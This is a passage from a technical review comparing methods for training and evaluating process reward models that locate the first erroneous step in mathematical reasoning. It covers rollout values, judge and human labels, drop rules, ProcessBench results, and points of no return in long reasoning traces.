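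The earlier example about the sum of two cubes shows how much the choice of rule matters. The value was 0.80 at the start and 0.80, 0.80, 0.35, 0.50, 0.10 and 0 after steps 1 to 6. Step 2 was false but harmless, step 3 was a valid but risky choice of method, and step 5 contained the error that made the answer wrong. The table assumes that the values are exact and that every successful rollout after step 5 explicitly corrects the error in that step.

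| Method | Flags the first step where | Step flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd*, OmegaPRM, *SCAN* | no rollout succeeds | 6 |
| Xie and colleagues | no rollout succeeds without correcting the step | 5 |
| EpicPRM | the value is at most half the starting value | 3 |
| *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* | the value is at most 70% of the starting value | 3 |
| *GenPRM* | the value falls too far below the previous one | 3, or 5 if the rule tolerates a fall to 44% |

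With only eight rollouts, the rule in the first row would flag step 5 about 43% of the time by chance. None of the rules flags step 2, the first false step, because the value does not change there. Finding it requires checking the claim itself. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used a language model for this check and kept only the training examples on which the model agreed with the rollouts, which left 1.5 million of 3 million.

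## Process reward models tested at finding the first error

Running rollouts after every step is too slow for many uses, but a trained process reward model (PRM) scores every step in one pass over the solution. ProcessBench requires a single step number as the answer, so a separate rule must choose that step from the scores.

### From scores to a step

Most published results use a *threshold rule*, which flags the first step whose score is below a cutoff. A *drop rule* flags the first step whose score is lower than the previous one by more than a set amount, much as a chess website does. The two rules can disagree, as these invented scores show:

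| Problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | First score below 0.5 | First fall of more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with one clear mistake | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Step 1 | Step 4 |
| Easy, with a gradual decline | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Step 4 | None |

If a PRM has learned to judge correctness, the choice of rule for locating the first error should matter little, because the scores will be near 1 before the first false step and near 0 from then on. The choice matters more if the PRM has learned to estimate value. On a hard problem, the value can be low before the solution contains any mistake, and a threshold then flags a correct step.

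Both rules need a cutoff. Nikulkov follows the usual ProcessBench procedure of choosing the cutoff that gives the best F1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and using it for the three harder parts of the benchmark.

### Labels from rollouts, a judge model and people

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba compared three sources of training labels. The team labelled 860,000 solutions with rollouts, then had a general 72-billion-parameter language model judge every step of the same solutions. For human labels, it used about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected. All the PRMs located errors with the threshold rule. The table gives their F1 scores:

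| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and by far the worst on Olympiad problems. Human labels gave the best overall result with less than a third of the data, although they covered only problems from MATH. The comparison between rollout labels and the judge's labels is cleaner because both were applied to the same solutions, while the human labels were applied to different ones.

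The PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41.3% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. The lower rate would be expected if the rollout-trained PRM's scores were values and the same cutoff applied to easy and hard problems. But low values on hard problems can't be the whole explanation, because a PRM the team trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels accepted 93.8% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions and located only 7.4% of the errors in flawed ones.

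More rollout data did not help much. A PRM trained on six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 questions reached an average F1 of 40.2. Replacing the good-or-bad labels with the share of rollouts that succeeded, which makes the PRM a direct estimator of value, also gave an average of 40.2.

The Qwen team then varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to count as good. Results got worse as the requirement rose, so requiring only one success worked best. This seems to conflict with EpicPRM's finding that steps with few successful rollouts were often wrong, but EpicPRM divides the value by its starting value, while the Qwen team used the same absolute cutoff for every problem. A strict absolute cutoff turns many sound steps on hard problems into negative examples.

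The most effective method was to keep only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge model agreed about the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this *consensus filter*. A PRM trained on them clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The team applied the same filter to a larger set to train its released models, which reached 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Rollouts therefore contributed to some of the best PRMs, but only where a model that had read the step agreed with them.

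### Correctness or the chance of success

The Qwen team explains these results by distinguishing reward models, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict eventual success. Training on rollout labels makes a PRM a value model, but ProcessBench tests it as a reward model.

The strongest test of this explanation is the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 19 of them, the same base model trained on human labels in 174, and the team's released 72-billion-parameter PRM in 342 (counts converted from the team's percentages). Training on rollouts does little to teach a model to mark such errors, because many of the steps would have been labeled good.

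The team checked a random selection of right answers from one of its own 7-billion-parameter models by hand and found flawed steps behind 5.1% of them on GSM8K, rising to 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects flawed reasoning can therefore lose points when developers evaluate it by *best-of-N selection*, where the PRM picks one of several candidate answers and gets credit if the answer is right. With eight candidates per problem, the three label sources ranked in the reverse order on this test: rollout labels led to 65.9% right answers, the judge's labels to 65.3% and human labels to 64.9%. All three did slightly worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time.

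The team also found that four publicly available PRMs, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The team concludes that these models have drifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. For a value model, though, a low point at the end of a failed solution is expected, because the chance of success is lowest once the wrong answer is written. Using the lowest score to locate the mistake would therefore often point to the final answer.

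If scores are values, the last one already takes account of everything before it, so multiplying the scores together makes no sense. The team found that for PRMs trained on rollouts, the last score alone selected better answers than the product or the minimum. The product and the minimum did better than the last score for PRMs trained on the judge's or people's labels. The original *Math-Shepherd* model doesn't fit this pattern, because all three methods worked about equally well for it.

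Sampling noise is another possible reason for the poor results of rollout labels, but reducing its effect may not help locate errors. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* describes a PRM that predicts both a value and how far to trust it. Compared with a standard PRM, it improved best-of-16 selection by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model. For error detection, the paper reports only that performance stayed at the standard level.

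### Training the scores to behave like values

The closest test of the drop rule comes from Nikulkov's *temporally coherent reward modeling*. An ordinary reward model is trained on pairs of responses, one marked as better, using only the score at the last token. Its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. One such model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, picked the better response 51.1% of the time when given only the first half of each response.

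Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training objective. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, they are

$$\sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2.$$

The left sum pulls every score towards the final one, and the right sum pulls each score towards the next. In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so each score should settle at the expected final score given the text so far. The scores then form a martingale, as exact values do.

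With these penalties, accuracy halfway through the responses rose to 84.7%, and accuracy at the end hardly changed. The scores are still only approximate expectations. Their errors are correlated with the scores, which would not happen if the model used all the information in the text. The score also often jumps at the token that ends the response.

In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout, while the coherent model's score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the remaining correct numbers. In a short algebra problem, the coherent model's score stays level for two correct steps and falls at the third, which incorrectly goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2.

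In other examples, the score drops where there is no mistake. When the response to a question about the capital of Italy is "It is Rome", the score falls during the first two words and jumps at "Rome". If the response adds that Rome is also known as the Eternal City, the score falls as the addition begins and only partly recovers once the addition proves to be true. The model was trained on preferences and seems to have learned to prefer short answers. A drop in its score can therefore reflect style or risk as well as error.

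For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a version on mathematical solutions, using only the correctness of the final answer as the label. He then considered three ways to measure the change at a step. One is the plain difference between the scores before and after it. Another first converts both scores with a sigmoid, the same logistic curve that chess websites use, and then subtracts. The last divides the converted score after the step by the one before. These measures can rank the same falls differently:

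| Score before and after | Plain fall | Fall after conversion | Ratio after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0 to −1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| −2 to −4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The first and last rows are equally bad by the plain difference, the middle row is worst by the converted difference, and the last row is worst by the ratio. Nikulkov chose the measure and cutoff with the best F1 on GSM8K but does not report which measure that was.

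Nikulkov's model had an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's PRM. Nikulkov used a general model with 8 billion parameters, while the Qwen team used a mathematical model with 72 billion. Their training data, labels and location rules also differ, so the 33-point gap does not show how much using drops lowers the score. Training data alone can have a large effect. The same kind of model scored 23.7 when Nikulkov trained it on general preferences instead of mathematics.

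The result looks better when compared with models of similar size. Two PRMs built on Llama 3.1 8B with rollout labels score 28.4 and 26.6. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM with rollout labels scores higher than Nikulkov's model on GSM8K (74.0 to 68.9) but lower on OlympiadBench (19.4 to 34.8). That pattern would make sense if measuring changes removed the effect of a problem's difficulty, but it is only suggestive because the models and data differ here too. Nikulkov tried only rules based on change, so his results do not show how a plain threshold would have performed on the same scores.

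### Rewards for progress

Differences in value can also enter at an earlier stage, as training labels. Setlur and colleagues reward a step for the progress it makes, which they measure with a second model called the prover. The reward is

$$V_t^{\text{model}} + \alpha\left(V_t^{\text{prover}} - V_{t-1}^{\text{prover}}\right),$$

where the superscript shows whose rollouts estimate the value and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. The bracket is the prover's value drop with its sign reversed. The model's own value remains in the sum, so a low reward can mean that the step did harm or only that the problem is hard.

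Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, tested these labels against plain rollout labels and a cheaper alternative of their own. Their method needs no rollouts. It measures how much a step $s$ raises the log-probability that a model gives to the right answer $A$ to question $q$, and subtracts the average rise for $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

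$$\log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

Suppose a step doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 but triples the probability of the only wrong answer considered, from 0.1 to 0.3. The reward is log 2 − log 3, or about −0.41, so the step is penalised even though it made the right answer more likely.

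Lee and colleagues labelled the same 80,000 solutions with each method and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. The table gives compute relative to plain rollouts.

| Labels | Average F1 | Labelling time | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 27.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Progress rewards | 36.6 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Contrastive | 34.6 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Rollouts for the first step, contrastive for the rest | 36.8 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

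A control that used rollouts for the first step and random labels for the rest scored only 18.7. All of these PRMs used a threshold to locate errors, so the differences in value affected only their training. Lee and colleagues chose the best threshold for each part of the benchmark, which somewhat inflates the scores relative to those from other studies.

Adding progress improved F1 by nearly nine points. Part of the gain may have come from the second model and the four extra rollouts per step used for the progress labels, rather than from the subtraction. A control that added the prover's value without subtracting the earlier value would settle this, but the comparison does not include one.

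The contrastive labels also measure change, and they beat plain rollouts without a second completer. But their success depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Lee and colleagues tested how often a PRM scores a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Using only the part of the formula for the right answer gave 41.9%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Using only the part for wrong answers gave 72.5%, and using both gave 76.5%. Lee and colleagues think that the part for the right answer rewards steps that make that answer more likely without teaching the model to reject misleading ones. The test counts every step after the first error as incorrect, which puts any measure of change at a disadvantage, since a later step may do no further harm.

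### Training without step labels

A PRM can learn from final answers without estimating values. Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Their PRM gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error and combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

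Here $\alpha$ is a temperature, unrelated to the weight on progress above. Training compares $\hat{p}$ with whether the final answer was wrong. If the four prefixes of a solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 1, the prediction is 0.65, above the plain average of 0.5, because prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight. With a very small $\alpha$, the prediction would be almost equal to the highest probability. When Jia and colleagues tried using only the maximum, the PRM learned to judge the complete solution and gave useless scores for all the other prefixes.

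Jia and colleagues compared the weakest-link method with others on the same *Math-Shepherd* solutions and the same 7-billion-parameter model. Three methods that use rollout labels, including *SCAN* and OmegaPRM, had average F1 scores between 27.8 and 30.8. A method that ranks steps by value reached 38.1, and the weakest-link method reached 40.2. They acknowledge that PRMs trained on human step labels still do better.

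One of their experiments suggests why. They trained a PRM on solutions from PRM800K, using only a label for whether each solution contained a false step. At the best temperature they tried, it nearly matched a PRM trained on labels for every step. So a PRM can learn to locate errors without training on their locations, provided that the label for the whole solution reflects whether its reasoning is sound. The correctness of the final answer is a poor substitute for that label, because so many right answers rest on flawed steps.

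Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, report results that fit this explanation. At every step, their PRM estimates the probability that the step *breaks* reasoning that was valid so far and the probability that it *repairs* reasoning that was not. If the reasoning has a 90% chance of being valid, and the next step has a break probability of 0.5 and a repair probability of 0.1, the chance that the reasoning is valid after that step is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Unlike a value, which estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer, this number estimates whether the reasoning so far is valid.

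This PRM reached an F1 of 58.3 when trained on a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K, 56.2 on outcome labels alone, and 65.8 on both. The outcome-only score was far above those of the other outcome-trained PRMs. However, the outcome labels had an advantage because they came from a dataset whose developers had used a judge model to remove doubtful cases, which should leave fewer right answers with bad reasoning. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the combined result only to 64.5, which is unsurprising on a benchmark that tests only for finding the first error.

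Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor final answers. They insert a plus sign after each step up to a possible error and a minus sign after the error itself, then read off how probable a language model finds those signs. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

and the score for a flawless solution is the sum over all the plus signs. Choosing the position with the highest score is a third location rule, and it can differ from a threshold. If a three-step solution has a probability of 0.6 for each plus sign, no step falls below 0.5. But an error at step 1 has a probability of 0.4, and a flawless solution only 0.6³ = 0.22, so this rule flags step 1.

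A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used directly in this way had an average F1 of about 37. Gadetsky and colleagues then had it score several solutions together, with each serving as context for the next, and trained a PRM to find the error positions that scored best. The average rose to about 48, with the largest gains on Olympiad problems. This PRM has nearly twice as many parameters as most of the others, but its results suggest that a language model's assessment of a step can locate errors at least as well as labels based on final answers.

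### ProcessBench standings in 2026

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report an average F1 of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM and 74.3 for one with 4 billion. The model writes an analysis of each step before judging it. Its input includes its earlier verdicts and the rest of the solution. Access to the later steps reduced how often the model placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6% of cases to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues say that much of the improvement comes from exploratory steps that look wrong until later reasoning justifies them. A value estimated from a prefix cannot take that later reasoning into account.

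The comparison leaves out the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scores higher but is about five times as large. The table lists these results beside those of the value-based scorers.

| Scorer | Parameters | What it learned from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, progress rewards | 4 billion | Rollouts from two models | 36.6 |
| Qwen team, rollout labels | 7 billion | Rollouts | 40.1 |
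| Nikulkov | 8 billion | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Qwen team, human labels | 7 billion | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Gan and colleagues | 4 billion | Human step labels and filtered outcomes | 65.8 |
| Qwen team, consensus filter | 7 billion | Rollouts and a judge that agree | 73.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 billion | A teacher model's analyses, then reinforcement learning | 75.8 |
| Qwen team, consensus filter | 72 billion | Rollouts and a judge that agree | 78.3 |

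Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best value-based scorer trails the best PRM by about 29 points. It trails the highest-scoring PRM in the table by 33 points.

General language models can do the same task without being trained as PRMs, acting as *critics* that read a solution and name the first false step. OpenAI's o1-mini is the strongest critic in both the Qwen team's comparison and Zhang and colleagues', with an F1 of 87.9, which is 43 points above Nikulkov's score. General models have improved so much since o1-mini came out in 2024 that its score is best read as a minimum for current critics. The general model that supplied the Qwen team's judge labels scored 61.2 as a critic, while the smaller PRM trained on those labels scored 46.5, so training did not pass on all of the judge's ability.

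## Long reasoning traces that revise themselves

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps. Models trained to reason at length write far more, and they often revise their reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on difficult MATH problems, with an average length of 144 sentences.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes up four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. When Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts after each sentence, the estimated value fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the value rises sharply. The model gets 419,430, works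 out that this has 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20 and checks its arithmetic. It doesn't explain the original mistake until sentence 66.

The claim about 20 digits is the first false step, but the model withdraws it and answers correctly. If the model had then made an error at sentence 70 that led to a wrong answer, the largest drop in estimated value might still have come before sentence 13. In that case, a rule that picks the largest drop would have selected a mistake that no longer mattered.

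How one estimates value also matters here. An older alternative to rollouts is to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. Sentence 13 looks unimportant by that measure, because the model has not yet done the calculation that leads to 19.

### Errors that never reach the answer

Measuring how often a solution reaches the right answer despite a false step requires separate labels for the answer and the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) collects 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question, in numbered steps. The labels record whether the final answer is right and which step, if any, is the first to contain a false claim.

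Of the 237 solutions, 130 were free of errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite a false step. In eight of those 24, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea that it later dropped. Another seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the requested result. The remaining two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. In one of them, the question was, in effect, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude, a different quantity, falls, but its answer was right because the frequency also falls.

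In the other 22 cases, the answer did not depend on the false claim, so any drop in value should be small or temporary. These were also polished solutions written for a reader. Withdrawn errors are probably more common in the raw reasoning a model produces before writing such a solution.

Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest false claim, even if the model later repairs it or a later mistake ruins the answer. Suppose a model writes in step 2 that a body falls from height 2R when the problem gives R, then makes a separate error in step 7 that determines the final number. They would label step 2. They chose this rule because they considered it more reliable than judging which error mattered most. They don't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they do count a false statement made while trying it.

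Even with these rules, labels for the first false step often differed. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately debated the labels for all of them. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In a pilot study with six human annotators, exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement.

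The study tested eight language models as monitors, which read each solution and named the first false step. The table shows where they flagged errors in the 107 flawed solutions.

| What the monitor received | Exact step | Too early | Too late | No step flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 26% | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| The solution and the right answer | 38% | 11% | 35% | 17% |

Giving the monitors the right answer helped them detect that something was wrong, but many of the extra flags came after the error. This might happen if a monitor compares the right answer with the trace's answer and works backwards. When the monitors read one step at a time without access to the rest, they found the exact step in only 19.6% of cases. Flags raised on a long trace while the model is still working may therefore be less reliable than flags raised on a finished one.

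Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the monitors a false answer key that listed the solution's own wrong answer as correct. In 177 cases, a monitor had earlier found the exact error without a key. The monitors accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false key, and in 2 when given the true key.

This study did not test rollouts or value drops, but rollouts depend on the answer key even more than the monitors do. If the key is wrong, the estimated value is the chance of reaching that wrong answer, so it could fall at the step where the model gets the problem right. Wrong keys are not rare in difficult material. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

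### Scoring the steps after an error

The usual training data for a PRM stop at the first false step or treat everything after it as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a PRM's judgment of solutions that reach the right answer after the model corrects its own errors, compared with correct solutions that contain no errors. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The Skywork PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM accepted 79% and 27%.

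Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on the definition. ProcessBench counts a solution as flawed if it contains any false step, so a PRM that rejected all the self-corrected solutions would be right by that standard. Yang and colleagues want a PRM to guide a model while it reasons, and for that purpose a PRM should recognise when the reasoning is sound again. They label the steps after an error by two rules:

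- A step that builds on the error is also wrong.
- A step that corrects the error, or starts a sound new approach, is correct.

OpenAI's o1 applied these rules to long traces, and Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the result. The table shows how three PRMs performed on individual steps. The table's F1 combines the two columns before it, so it is not comparable with ProcessBench scores.

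| PRM | Accepted steps that were correct | Correct steps that the PRM accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 85.0% | 80.6% | 82.8 |
| Qwen team | 63.4% | 97.2% | 76.8 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 86.3% | 37.6% | 52.3 |

The Qwen team's PRM accepts too many bad steps, and the one trained on rollout labels rejects most of the good ones. The new PRM best balances these two errors, but it probably has some advantage because o1 helped determine both its training labels and the test labels.

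Rollout labels are less reliable on long traces that revise themselves, because the completer corrects more of the errors. Yang and colleagues had two completers label the same 1,000 solutions by the *Math-Shepherd* rule. The completers agreed on 79% of the steps, and less often on longer solutions. Rollouts also require a lot of computation. Running eight after each of about a million steps took 23,040 GPU-hours, or more than two and a half years on a single GPU.

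In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by leaving out models that search and backtrack, because their paths "can obscure" the computation behind a single step. They map how a model's internal components influence one another while it writes a step, then train a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the structure of that map. The classifier ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one 92.5% of the time on synthetic arithmetic and 70.2% of the time on GSM8K.

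### Where long traces become unrecoverable

Subhnil and colleagues study the point of no return, which is easier to define on a trace that revises itself. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The smaller model had 28,699 failed traces and the larger one had 24,871. For each failed trace, they ran rollouts from the bare problem, after each of the first two steps, and then after every second step. They ran 8 rollouts from most of these prefixes and 16 from some.

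Their definition uses the highest value still to come, so a temporary drop does not count. In the example below, which uses invented values, the model makes a false claim at step 2, withdraws it at step 3 and makes a different mistake at step 5.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Best value still to come | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |

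The largest drop is at step 2, and a rule that flags the first step without a successful rollout would also pick it. The best value still to come stays above the threshold of 0.1 until step 5, so step 5 is the point of no return. An older rule picks the first step with the lowest estimated value. On traces with a point of no return partway through, this rule picked that point only 15% of the time for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

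The failed traces fell into three types:

| Type of failed trace | Share, 4 billion | Share, 8 billion | Judged probably right, 4 billion | Judged probably right, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (almost no chance at any point) | 55.6% | 53.2% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Point of no return partway through | 39.2% | 38.2% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss (still recoverable at the last prefix tested) | 5.2% | 8.6% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

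In more than half of the failures, no single step turned a promising trace into a hopeless one. A largest-drop rule would still select a step in each of these traces. The 4,096-token limit on rollouts may have made this group somewhat too large. A trace could have been recoverable early on, when the model needed more than 4,096 tokens to finish, but not by the time it needed fewer.

In traces with a point of no return, its median position was 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. The value just before it was usually already low, although in some traces it stayed above 0.25 until then. The drop at the point of no return can't be larger than the value before it, so in many traces this step probably only completed a decline whose largest drop came earlier.

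Subhnil and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small network that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right. The last two columns of the table give the share of failed traces to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of being right at the end. Its predictions were well calibrated across all traces, yet it predicted success for most of those that rollouts showed to be lost. A learned value that stays high cannot reveal the drop. For the larger model, the probe's prediction at the point of no return was only half a percentage point lower than at other steps in similar positions, and for the smaller model there was no detectable difference.

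A second probe used rollout success rates as its training labels for failed traces. For the larger model, the first probe scored a trace that had passed a point of no return above a near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference.

### The length of the trace as a baseline

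Because points of no return come late, one can guess their position without reading the trace. Subhnil and colleagues do this with a *length rule*, which picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. With a fraction of 0.75, it picks step 18 in a trace of 25 steps. They chose the fraction that worked best on other problems and counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled one. This standard is generous because a correct guess only narrows the search to five long steps.

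They compared the rule with three kinds of probe:

- The *pointer probe* reads a finished trace and learns directly from labelled points of no return.
- The *value probe* learns to predict the success rate of rollouts, and the researchers apply the definition of the point of no return to its predictions.
- The *largest-drop probe* learns only from final answers and picks the step where its own predicted value falls most.

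| Probe | Model | Traces tested | Probe's score | Length rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 4 billion | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value | 4 billion | 205–242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Largest drop | 4 billion | 205–242 per run | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value | 8 billion | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

Each score is an average over five training runs. In five runs with each of two training settings, the pointer probe never beat the length rule. Averaging the predictions of five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one setting and 1.7 points in the other, though the 1.7-point gain could have been chance. Neither the value probe nor the largest-drop probe beat the rule, even when given extra information about the model's uncertainty.

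The largest-drop result is the closest this study comes to testing the chess method, but the test is imperfect. The drops are in a probe's predictions, and such predictions can be poor. The value probe's average error was larger than if it had predicted zero at every step. The target was also the point of no return, not the step with the largest drop. The result is a good reason to distrust drops in values learned from final answers. It is much weaker evidence about drops measured with rollouts, and it is no evidence about finding the first false step.

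A software error may have lowered all the probes' scores. The software read each step's activations up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the traces, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

They think that noise in the labels matters more. The labels come from rollouts, and a few unlucky rollouts can move the labelled point of no return. If the last recoverable prefix has a value of 0.2, all eight rollouts from it fail 17% of the time, and the label moves to an earlier step. Since only every second step had rollouts, it moves by at least two steps, which is the whole margin for error. With four rollouts, the chance of this rises to 41%. The 4-billion tests of the value and largest-drop probes used labels from a smaller set of rollouts, in which 370 of the 818 labelled steps had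 only four. Subhnil and colleagues compared labels with ones based on more rollouts, and found that labels from 16 rollouts agreed 75% of the time and labels from 8 agreed 64% of the time.

Noise on this scale could hide a modest advantage of the pointer probe over the length rule, and the small gain from averaging probes is consistent with this. Noise less convincingly explains the result for the largest-drop probe, which scored almost 18 points below the rule on the same labels. The highest score a perfect method could reach is unknown, but comparing the labels from two independent sets of rollouts, step by step, would give an estimate.

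Rollouts themselves seem to do far better. A search that tests a few prefixes and then narrows the range, much like OmegaPRM's binary search, came within two steps of the label in 80.4% of traces, testing an average of 6.6 prefixes. But Subhnil and colleagues ran this search on the stored rollouts that had produced the labels, so the result shows that the search can skip many prefixes without losing much accuracy, but not that new rollouts would lead to the same step.

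### Replacing a step and continuing

One can also test a step by replacing it and comparing the outcomes, rather than comparing the value before and after it. A chess engine similarly compares the move played with its alternatives.

Bogdan and colleagues used the model to generate replacement sentences. For each original sentence, they ran 100 rollouts from just before it and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept only rollouts whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the two groups' final answers.

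Leaving out the rollouts that repeat the sentence makes a big difference when the model has a habit of writing it. If $q$ is the probability that the model writes a sentence with the same meaning, the value before the sentence is

$$V_{t-1} = q\,V_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{different}},$$

so the ordinary value drop is

$$V_{t-1} - V_{\text{same}} = (1-q)\,(V_{\text{different}} - V_{\text{same}}).$$

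The filter removes the factor $1-q$. In the earlier example, where the model misreads a question 95% of the time, the filtered comparison gives the full difference of 0.90 instead of a drop of 0.045. However, only about five of 100 rollouts would contain a different reading, so the estimate would be based on only those.

The filter has a weakness when used to find errors in mathematics. It compares meanings with a general model of sentence similarity and keeps a replacement only if it and the original are less similar than a typical pair of sentences. "The last term is −10" and "the last term is +10" would probably count as similar, so the filter could discard a replacement that corrects a sign error.

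The measure also does not distinguish helpful sentences from harmful ones. Bogdan and colleagues calculate how far the distribution of final answers shifts (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), so a sentence that leads the trace to the right answer can score as highly as one that leads it away. A shift from one wrong answer to another counts too. To find mistakes, one would have to check separately whether the success rate fell.

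Across the 20 traces, the sentences with the largest effects were mostly those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or backtracks. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence, about a third of the total, but had smaller effects on average. The model could solve each of these problems between 25% and 75% of the time, so the estimated value had room to rise or fall. If the pattern holds more widely, large changes in value on long traces will often occur where the model chooses or changes its approach, while the first mistake may be a faulty calculation. Twenty traces from one model are not enough to settle this, and Bogdan and colleagues say that they did not formally examine error correction.

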